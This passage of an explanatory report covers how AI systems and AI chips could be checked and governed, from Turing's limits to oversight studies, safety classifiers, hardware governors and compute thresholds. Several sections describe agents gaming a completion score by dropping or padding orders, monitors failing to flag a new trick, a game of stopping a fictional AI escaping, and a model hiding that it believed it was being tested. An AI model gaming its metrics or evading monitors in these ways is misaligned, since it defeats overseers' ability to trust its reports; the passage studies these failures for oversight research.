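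Turing proved his result by contradiction. Suppose one program, the predictor, could always tell whether another program would finish. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what is predicted, running for ever if the prediction is that it will finish and stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever. Either prediction would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is always right.

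Even a single program can be hard to check. In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. A program could try every combination and do something harmful if it found one that worked. This program would be harmless because the search would never succeed, but a checker in 1990 could not have established that, since Andrew Wiles only completed the proof in 1994.

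The same limit applies to almost any question about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem extends it to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof.

However, Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of control requires a checker to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, their impossibility result no longer holds, because a checker could prevent harm by blocking everything. A more useful checker would approve the programs it can verify as harmless and block the rest, as a chip that demands proof-carrying code would. In 1990 it would have mistakenly blocked the Fermat program, but that mistake would not have been dangerous.

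The proof also depends on programs that may run for ever. If a program has to stop after a million steps, a checker can run it in isolation for a million steps and see what it does. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building AI systems that always finish. Current language models come close to this, since they do limited arithmetic for each token and their operators can cap the length of an answer. So Turing's result isn't the main obstacle to checking them. Even after seeing a model's answer in a trial run, the checker doesn't know what a reader will do with it.

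Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricted programs would be useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty, where a superintelligent system would need to respond to the state of the whole world. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove how much usefulness a system would lose under a cautious checker.

### Checking can be easier than doing

One reply to the objection is that a weak checker can often judge work it couldn't have done, just as a short program can check a proof that took a huge search to find. If harm could be checked for in this way, a small checker could supervise a very capable model.

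The comparison works for proofs because the rules of logic determine whether each step is right. Researchers have tested how far it extends to less clear-cut tasks by having weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used four games, in which the overseer had to judge a debate, find a hidden flaw in a program, identify the secret killer in the party game Mafia, or stop a fictional AI from escaping its company.

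The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many points. From the results, they estimated that oversight of a model whose general ability was 400 points above the overseer's would succeed 51.7% of the time for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape game. The rates fell further for stronger models. The models they used are now well out of date, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

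These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. The chain is like the endless series of checkers in the circularity objection, but it stops after a few steps. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances of success at each step.

A chain of checkers can improve a check that is already fairly easy, but it makes a hard one less likely to succeed. Suppose the task gives the overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally capable model. Against a model 400 points more capable, its advantage falls to 200 points and it wins 76% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step covers only 200 points of ability, so the overseer at each step has a 400-point advantage and wins 91% of the time. The chance of winning both steps is about 83%. Adding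 a third step lowers this slightly, to 82%. If the task doesn't favour the overseer at all, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two steps only 6%.

Giving a weak checker an adviser can also help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. They then added a critic, which read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs it made no measurable difference.

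The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. The improvement therefore came from another strong AI, but the arrangement isn't circular, because the judge doesn't have to trust claims it can test. For example, if the critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through what the program does with that input. The judge has no equally safe way to test a claim that a set of instructions would produce a working weapon.

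The results are less encouraging for questions of fact. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Debate gave AI judges no consistent benefit in most settings.

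This reply gives up certainty, and it gives up most of its value when the checker has no way to test what it reads.

### A checker can refuse by default

A weak checker can also make up for what it doesn't understand by blocking anything it can't clear. It will still make mistakes, but the aim is for all of them to be on the safe side. This makes the system less useful, because the checker also blocks some harmless work.

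Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a cautious checker blocks every harmful request along with 5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 100 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, or about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. Most companies would switch it off if they could, because it would disappoint so many users. A hardware governor could prevent them from doing so, but just as many harmless requests would be blocked.

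*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a more careful way to set the level of caution, using an oversight method that gives formal guarantees while an AI agent is working. It draws on conformal methods, which use past cases with known answers to choose a threshold. For instance, if a checker scores 1,000 known harmful actions for suspicion and 950 of them score above 0.3, blocking everything above 0.3 should let through about 5% of similar harmful actions. This type of guarantee usually requires new cases to resemble the old ones, and a clever opponent will look for one that doesn't.

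Refusing by default works well when many actions are easy to approve, such as running a program that comes with a proof of memory safety. But a checker enforcing the rule that a language model must never cause harm would have to block the model altogether if it required certainty.

### A narrow checker for a narrow harm

The most successful checkers in use look for only a few kinds of serious harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built classifiers that check only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

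The checker works in two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple calculation on the numbers that the guarded model produces internally as it reads and writes. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. If the score passes a threshold, a separate model reads the whole exchange and gives a second score, and the checker combines the two. This separate model is a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller than the model it guards.

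Most of the saving in computation comes from the probe, which uses numbers the guarded model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of requests for refusal. The system needed 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. An earlier version, described in 2025, refused 0.38% of requests and added 23% to the computing needed to run the model.

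Anthropic also paid people to try to get past the classifiers. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. One discovery is too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, but testers had found 13 such weaknesses in the previous generation in about 695,000 attempts.

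*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar two-stage arrangement for Google's models. A probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model that takes more compute to run.

These results suggest that a useful checker need not be as intelligent as the system it checks. An extremely simple probe can work because it uses the model's own internal representation of the conversation. But humans tested Anthropic's classifiers, and the model was not trying to hide anything, so the results don't show that a small checker could restrain a much more capable AI that was trying to avoid detection.

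A small experiment in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows where narrow checkers fail. An AI agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders marked complete. It could cheat by removing difficult orders from its list or marking orders complete without evidence. Honest mistakes could make the score equally misleading. Kezendirane tested several monitors on 14 episodes with attempted cheating and 35 honest failures.

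| Monitor | Cheating caught (of 14) | False alarms on honest failures (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, cautious instructions | 4 | 0 |
| Same small model, stricter instructions | 13 | 20 |
| More capable model | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

The small monitor was the same model as the agent, so matching the agent's ability was not enough to make it reliable. The two rules did best although they involve no intelligence, partly because they check for the same two tricks that Kezendirane used to define cheating.

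Kezendirane then wrote episodes with a third trick, which neither the rules nor the monitors' instructions mentioned. The agent raised the share of orders marked complete by adding easy ones to its list and completing them. The more capable monitor usually described this correctly, but flagged none of 25 new examples as cheating. The small monitor flagged all 25 when it could read the full record, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened.

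A narrow checker therefore doesn't protect against dangers its designers didn't think of. That may be acceptable for weapons, where experts can list many of the dangerous techniques. It is much less acceptable if the worry is that a highly capable AI will invent something new.

### Avoiding the judgement or leaving it to people

A chip can enforce permission and quantity rules without being as intelligent as the system it checks, because these rules don't require it to judge consequences. For the same reason, they can't stop a licensed user from doing harm with a model below the cap.

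People can instead make the judgement, with the chip only carrying out their decision. For example, a regulator could examine a model and then sign its licence. This avoids trusting an AI to check an AI, but people are slow and make mistakes too.

Carro and colleagues collected judgements from 507 people on questions outside their expertise. They arranged for about half of each group to start with a mistaken view. Only 41.3% picked the right answer before hearing AI experts debate, and 57.6% did afterwards. Hearing a single AI expert argue for one answer, which might be wrong, did not improve accuracy. The best method combined several people's votes, giving some more weight than others, and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate helped, but even the best groups were wrong about a third of the time on questions with only two possible answers.

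AI services also produce far too much output for people to read. If a service answers a million requests a day and one person can review 200, reviewing every request would take 5,000 people. A classifier that flagged only 0.05% of requests would leave 500, which three people could handle. But the reviewers would never see the harmful requests that the classifier missed, so the service would still depend on a weak checker.

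Companies have mostly responded by using AI to watch AI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of the AI agents that developers use internally. It calls for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test a list of claims about these monitors, including that "the monitors are trusted". This is the third statement of the circularity objection, and in practice companies have to answer it with testing because they can't prove the claim.

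### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity may catch things that the model never writes down. This matters more as models get better at solving problems without showing their reasoning. In December, Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than the company's earlier models. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

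*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary language. It consists of two models trained together. The first turns a set of internal numbers into a written description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was taking a test but did not say so.

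Both trained models begin as copies of the model they examine, so the reader has about the same abilities as the system it reads. That helps with the problem of weak checkers, but it also means that people rely on a model derived from the one they are checking to interpret that model's internal state. The training rewards the pair for recovering the numbers and doesn't explicitly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods.

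Lindsey's update reports that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The British government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could stop working as AI develops.

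For now, these monitors are a promising addition to other checks. A chip that stopped a data centre whenever one raised an alarm would rely on evidence that its makers don't yet fully trust.

### Would a learned checker be safer in silicon?

A learned checker, like any AI model, consists of weights, which a chip could store in circuits that nobody can rewrite. Someone who controls the software around a model can remove a software checker or replace it with a more lenient one, but could not easily do either if the checker were part of the chip.

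A probe would fit easily on a chip. The one Cunningham and colleagues describe for Gemma 3 27B would have about 190,000 weights, which take up less than half a megabyte at two bytes each. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 gigabytes. But a probe only works on the model it was trained on, because another model's internal numbers are arranged differently. A chip with a permanent probe could therefore check only one model, and probably only one version of it. Ma and Forzani note that a classifier on the chip would at least keep the whole process, from detection to throttling, inside the hardware.

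Permanent weights also make the checker's mistakes permanent. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after testers found new ways around them, and it could deploy the improved version without replacing any chips. If the old version had been built into the silicon, every chip already sold would have kept its weaknesses. An attacker who owned one of those chips could also test the checker privately for years, and a method that worked on one chip would work on all the others.

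Storing the weights in signed firmware is a better compromise, because the maker could still correct errors but the owner couldn't swap in a lenient checker. The permanent circuit would only have to confirm that an approved, up-to-date checker was running. The protection would then depend on the signing key, since anyone who held it could sign a weaker checker.

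## Can such a mechanism be built and protected?

Chip companies could probably add a simple licence check within a few years, because many of the parts are already on sale. It is much harder to build a mechanism that a determined owner, especially a government, cannot remove.

### Which parts are ready?

Ansari rates each of the twenty mechanisms in the survey on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has working prototypes or products. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible on paper but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is an idea with no clear route to building it. Some mechanisms appear more than once in the table because an easy version is closer to ready than a tougher one.

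| Readiness | Monitoring chips | Checking claims about their use | Enforcing limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; recognising AI work when users cooperate; rough power readings; customs data | On-site inspections | Suspending cloud accounts; export controls; legal duties to report large training runs |
| Near-term | Recognising disguised AI work; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; a chip registry | Attestation using commercial security features | Limits on cluster size set outside the chip; full controls on chip production |
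| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; tamper-resistant location checks | Proof of how a developer trained a model; guarantee processors; attestation that can withstand a state | Off-switches in the chip; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Limits on connections built into the chip |

Almost everything in the top row works without any change to the chip. That is enough for a government regulating companies on its own territory, since it can demand their records and punish them for lying. Rival states in a treaty would have much less reason to trust each other's records. They would want proofs of training, built-in off-switches and chips that count operations, all of which still require R&D. This mismatch is Ansari's main finding. Inspections, which a treaty would also need, are ready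 now, but inspectors cannot watch every data centre all the time.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made further progress that they have not published.

### How long would it take?

The CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to become widespread. If the leading firms started in January 2027, the mechanism would be ready between July 2028 and January 2031, and widespread between July 2032 and January 2035.

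Development time matters because governments can require the mechanism only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari roughly estimates that this advantage could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. Even a fast project would miss the 2032 date, and a slow one would barely meet the 2036 date.

Petrie and Aarne get a similar total, 3.7 to 7.9 years, in a different way. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for the most advanced training.

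The replacement time depends on how quickly the stock of chips grows. Petrie and Aarne use Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had a governor from a certain date and all the old chips stayed in use, the old chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months, 19% after two years and less than 4% after four years. If growth slowed, their share would fall more slowly.

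Retrofitting could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace the network card that connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre, because a company other than the accelerator's designer can make the replacement. They outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work. If the new card fitted easily into existing systems, deployment could begin within two to four years.

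They wanted the hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies plan to build this decade. That now looks unlikely. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured a FlexHEG device or a chip with Petrie's embedded off-switches, or tested either against physical attacks.

### Old chips and scattered training

Even a small share of the world's chips can provide a lot of computing power. A million H100s working at 40% of their rated speed could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a week. If those million chips were only 4% of the total, a treaty that covered the other 96% would still leave enough computing power for a very large secret project.

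Gomes warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees, so coverage would be partial. A firmware update could add a basic licence check to some of them. But owners can refuse the update, and a chip that has never needed a licence will keep working without one.

A treaty could require owners to register old chips and retrofit or scrap them, but this would work only for chips that inspectors know about. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide the chips' destination.

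Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that a developer could in theory have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. If the jobs ran at different cloud companies, no single company would see a large run. FlexHEG could connect the jobs by tracking the data that passed between them, but only if all the chips involved had guarantee processors.

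Scattered training has become more practical because newer methods need far less communication between chips. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised their results only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent communication also makes the traffic harder to recognise. Ansari says it is still unclear whether scattered training can keep up with the most advanced models.

### Who would try to break it?

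The protection a governor needs depends on who owns the chip. Ansari describes three levels of adversary. A company that wants to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly try to change the software, and signed firmware can in principle prevent that. A well-funded criminal or militant group might also attack the hardware, but probably only a small number of chips. A state has specialist laboratories that can take a chip apart.

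Altering chips one at a time is slow even for a state, so altering thousands is implausible. A more serious danger is that a state could plant a flaw during design or manufacture that would be in every chip from that production run.

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the secure hardware already on sale. Ansari therefore argues that a governor does not need to be unbreakable. For companies and non-state groups, breaking it should cost more than obeying the rule. For states, it should be tamper-evident, meaning that breaking it leaves evidence an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, already works this way, with seals, cameras and visits.

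Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and secretly alters 10,000 of them to train a forbidden model. If inspectors examine 50 chips chosen at random, they have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If they recognise tampering in only half of the altered chips they examine, they still have a 92% chance of detecting it. If the country alters only ten chips, the inspectors will almost certainly miss them, but ten chips are far too few to train a very large model.

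Tamper-evidence therefore suits rules about large training runs. It offers much less protection against someone who wants to run one dangerous model on a few chips.

The inspections also have to be unpredictable. Under the Chip Security Act, "periodic" audits would be enough, but Rehman points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first.

Tamper-evidence doesn't stop an owner who no longer minds being caught. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. Other countries knew about the breach immediately, as the seals were meant to ensure, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

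Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction for chips. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to check what an owner has already done with a chip, but guaranteeing how the chip will be used in future requires an enclosure that permanently disables it before the owner can bypass the rules.

Enclosures that react to tampering already exist for other hardware. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under a US government security standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of them. Adapting such enclosures to AI chips would be difficult, partly because they would have to let out the heat, and one modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater.

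A sealed enclosure is also hard to repair. If 1 chip in 100 fails each year, a sealed cabinet of 72 chips has about an even chance of losing at least one within a year. The manufacturer could include spare chips, but that would add to the cost.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to make a chip slow down for one kind of work. In early 2021, people were buying its gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid computer owners for winning a guessing contest, so faster guessing earned more money. Gamers could not find cards to buy, so Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 to recognise Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* explains that the aim was to get the cards to gamers. The company launched a separate product for miners at the same time.

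The code that recognized mining was in the driver, the software through which a computer uses the card. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, Nvidia had described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, which was supposed to protect the limit.

The card went on sale on 25 February. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that by 16 March Nvidia itself had released a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia said it had included internal code by accident. It withdrew the driver, but miners could keep and share the copies they already had.

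Nvidia then updated the limiter for cards shipped from mid-May (Laptop Mag, *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*). By August the mining company NiceHash had software that restored 70% of the normal mining speed. In May 2022 NiceHash announced a full unlock (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022), which worked on all but two of the limited models (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). The improved limiter had lasted about a year, and was only partly effective for much of it.

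AI training would probably be harder for a chip to recognise than Ethereum mining was. Ethereum mining followed one published procedure, and a miner who changed the calculation would have got a wrong answer and earned nothing. AI developers have far more freedom to change how a training run looks to the chip, because many methods and schedules can produce a useful model.

But the case is weaker evidence about the best governor designs. Smith describes Nvidia's limiter as essentially a software security system. Once someone had bypassed it, every other miner could download the solution, whereas someone attacking a sealed enclosure would have to repeat at least some of the work on each one. Miners also faced no inspections, and their gaming cards didn't need a licence to keep running. If the RTX 3060 had needed a new licence every month, and each licence had required the latest driver, Nvidia's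 mistake would have mattered for a month at most.

The mistake matters for any governor because the chip's maker can sign software that removes the limit, and can do so by accident.

### What would it cost honest users?

A guarantee processor on the route into and out of an accelerator might delay the data, and encryption would use some computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic between neighbouring chips would use 3% of it, equivalent to switching off 3,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000. Encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would use about 0.5%.

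Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an overhead of 1% to 2% ordinarily, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level support. Their encryption figures are rough calculations rather than measurements. Ansari notes that published research has not yet addressed the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. Special encryption circuits could reduce that overhead.

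False alarms may be a bigger problem. The classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy were tested on ten model designs, using data from a cooperative computing centre. Suppose a research centre runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of work. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs, but also 495 other jobs, such as climate simulations. Asking for an explanation each time would be a nuisance, and stopping the jobs would seriously disrupt the centre's research.

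A company that triggers a false alarm might have to reveal secret work to prove its innocence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could instead construct a harmless job that triggers the same alarm. They also describe how dishonest users could change a forbidden job little by little until it passed the classifier. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but a state might obtain it anyway, and some treaties would require that everyone be able to examine it. Keeping old records and checking them again whenever the classifier improves would deter secret cheating better.

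Faults in the governor could also stop legitimate work. If an enclosure destroys its accelerator when it detects tampering, the owner loses an expensive chip with each false alarm. An owner with 100,000 chips and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 chips per year would lose about ten a year, which a large data centre could probably tolerate.

Many chips failing at once would be much worse. A faulty rule update, or a breakdown in the regulator's licensing system, could stop the accelerators in a hospital and a vaccine laboratory on the same day. Longer licences would reduce this danger. If chips had three-month licences that were renewed a month early, the regulator would have a month to repair its system before anyone lost service. But smuggled chips would also keep working for longer before their licences expired.

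Slowing an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it would not always help. In one RAND design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. A hospital AI that normally took ten seconds to analyse a scan would then take almost 17 minutes. That might be acceptable for a routine appointment but not for a suspected stroke.

### Prototypes and promises

The working prototypes are much simpler than the full designs. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. They also describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on software that uses keys inside the processors to sign a record of how a developer trained a model. Such a record could help a developer prove what it did, but it wouldn't stop the developer from running something else unrecorded.

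*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes monitoring a whole data centre's outside connections. The design is still conceptual, but it needs only parts that are already available. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators producing 200 million tokens per second would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, which ordinary equipment could handle. Researchers could test the idea with a single server on each side.

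Nvidia has moved towards checking where its chips are, but not controlling what they do. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips but cannot change how the chips work. Nvidia said in the announcement that its accelerators have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The software could also estimate a chip's location, starting with the Blackwell generation, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia was still considering what it could do for older chips.

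On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and told newer cloud providers outside the United States that they must use its location software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 accelerators. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

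The location check relies partly on the time a message takes to travel. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets back a signed reply within five milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, and its owner could delay the reply but not make it arrive sooner.

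Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. Voltgrid News cites a figure from the research centre CSET of 20 miles at best. Either would be accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to identify which building the chip was in.

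American law may soon make such checks more common. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members want to add the measures to the annual defence bill.

The March text of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, using techniques feasible when the act becomes law. This would favour location software and audits over circuits that count operations, which nobody has finished developing. Ansari argues that governments should fund the missing research before they pass laws that depend on it, because an unenforceable rule damages the regulator's credibility.

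## Which measurable limit could stand for danger?

Nobody has found a measurement that picks out only the dangerous AI systems. In his 2023 testimony, Russell said researchers could not write down "a useful safety criterion that would prohibit just those systems" that threaten human existence, or define the earlier systems that might lead to them. Lawmakers and companies therefore limit a measurable stand-in that tends to rise with danger.

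Speed limits restrict driving fast, which harms nobody in itself, because speed is easy to measure and crashes get worse as it rises. Setting a similar limit for AI is harder because the link between danger and the amount of computing used to train a model keeps changing, as the same amount produces a more capable model each year.

### Limits on training computation

The usual stand-in for danger is the number of operations in a training run. The table shows two legal thresholds and a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre for hard caps.

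| Limit | Size | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for training | The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents | Duties took effect in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP for training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to tell the government about its training plans and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
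| Aguirre's caps | 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model | Nobody may train or run the model | Proposal |

Models above either legal threshold are still allowed. The European threshold creates a presumption that a model is risky, which its developer can try to rebut. The American figure of 10^26 is still used in California, where a law signed in September 2025 requires developers of models above it to publish safety information.

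In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for firm prohibitions to stop a runaway towards superintelligence, and argues that they need definitions "as crisp as possible". Expiring chip licences would help to enforce the prohibitions. His cap on training computation is about twice what Grok 4's training used. His cap on computing speed equals about 50,000 H100s at full rated speed. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 trillion operations per token, so it could still produce up to 50 million tokens a second under this cap.

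Guarantee processors could one day check the size of a training run, but for now regulators rely on the figures developers report. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check those figures.

### How a fixed cap drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, for example by choosing better data or changing the network's design. If methods become *a* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap *C* allows as much as

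*C* × *a*^*t*

would have allowed at the start. With *a* = 3, a cap of 10^26 FLOP behaves like 3 × 10^26 after one year and 9 × 10^26 after two. Equivalently, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, barely more than the EU threshold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes *a* about 2.8, but the paper's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so *a* could be from 1.8 to 5.3. After five years, a cap of 10^26 would allow the performance that initially required about 2 × 10^27 if *a* is 1.8, or 4 × 10^29 if *a* is 5.3.

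The rate may also have changed since 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If AI systems are now finding some of those gains, an average from the years before they could is probably too low.

### What the count leaves out

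A regulator could lower the cap as methods became more efficient, but some other ways of making a model more capable add little or nothing to the compute count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind writers, describes several.

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training computation. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra reinforcement learning, which likely took less than 10% as much computation as the original pretraining. On a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o 48%, a gap that a regulator looking only at total training computation would not have expected.

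Fine-tuning after a model's release causes the same problem. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a second company uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train it in hacking. The total is still below 10^26 FLOP, although the fine-tuned model may be far more dangerous than the original.

A developer can also copy a stronger model by training a smaller one to imitate its outputs, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and used 3% of its computation. If a company used 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and achieved the same saving, the copy would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU threshold. A regulator could add the larger model's computation to the copy's total. This is possible when one company owns both models, but much harder when a developer collects the outputs through an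 ordinary customer account.

Some of a model's ability comes from computation after training. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, and a program can check whether an answer is right. If the user runs the model ten times, the chance that at least one answer is right is 89%. Models can also spend longer reasoning before they answer, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws built around the size of the training run do not fit this approach well. A chip could count the operations used after training too, but a cap on them would have to distinguish one user asking a very hard question from a thousand users asking easy ones.

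Compute thresholds fail most clearly for small specialised models. Russell describes a drug-discovery system that researchers redirected towards poisons. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including some that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. An H100 running at full rated speed for six hours would do about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a two-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. The revoked order's lower threshold for biological models was still more than 2,000 times that number of operations.

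Epoch AI still considers training computation a useful measure. A company decides roughly how much to spend before a training run begins, an auditor can check the amount afterwards, and the most capable new models will probably continue to come from the largest budgets. These are good reasons to use a threshold to choose which models to examine closely, but much weaker reasons to let a chip treat everything below it as safe.

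### Test scores

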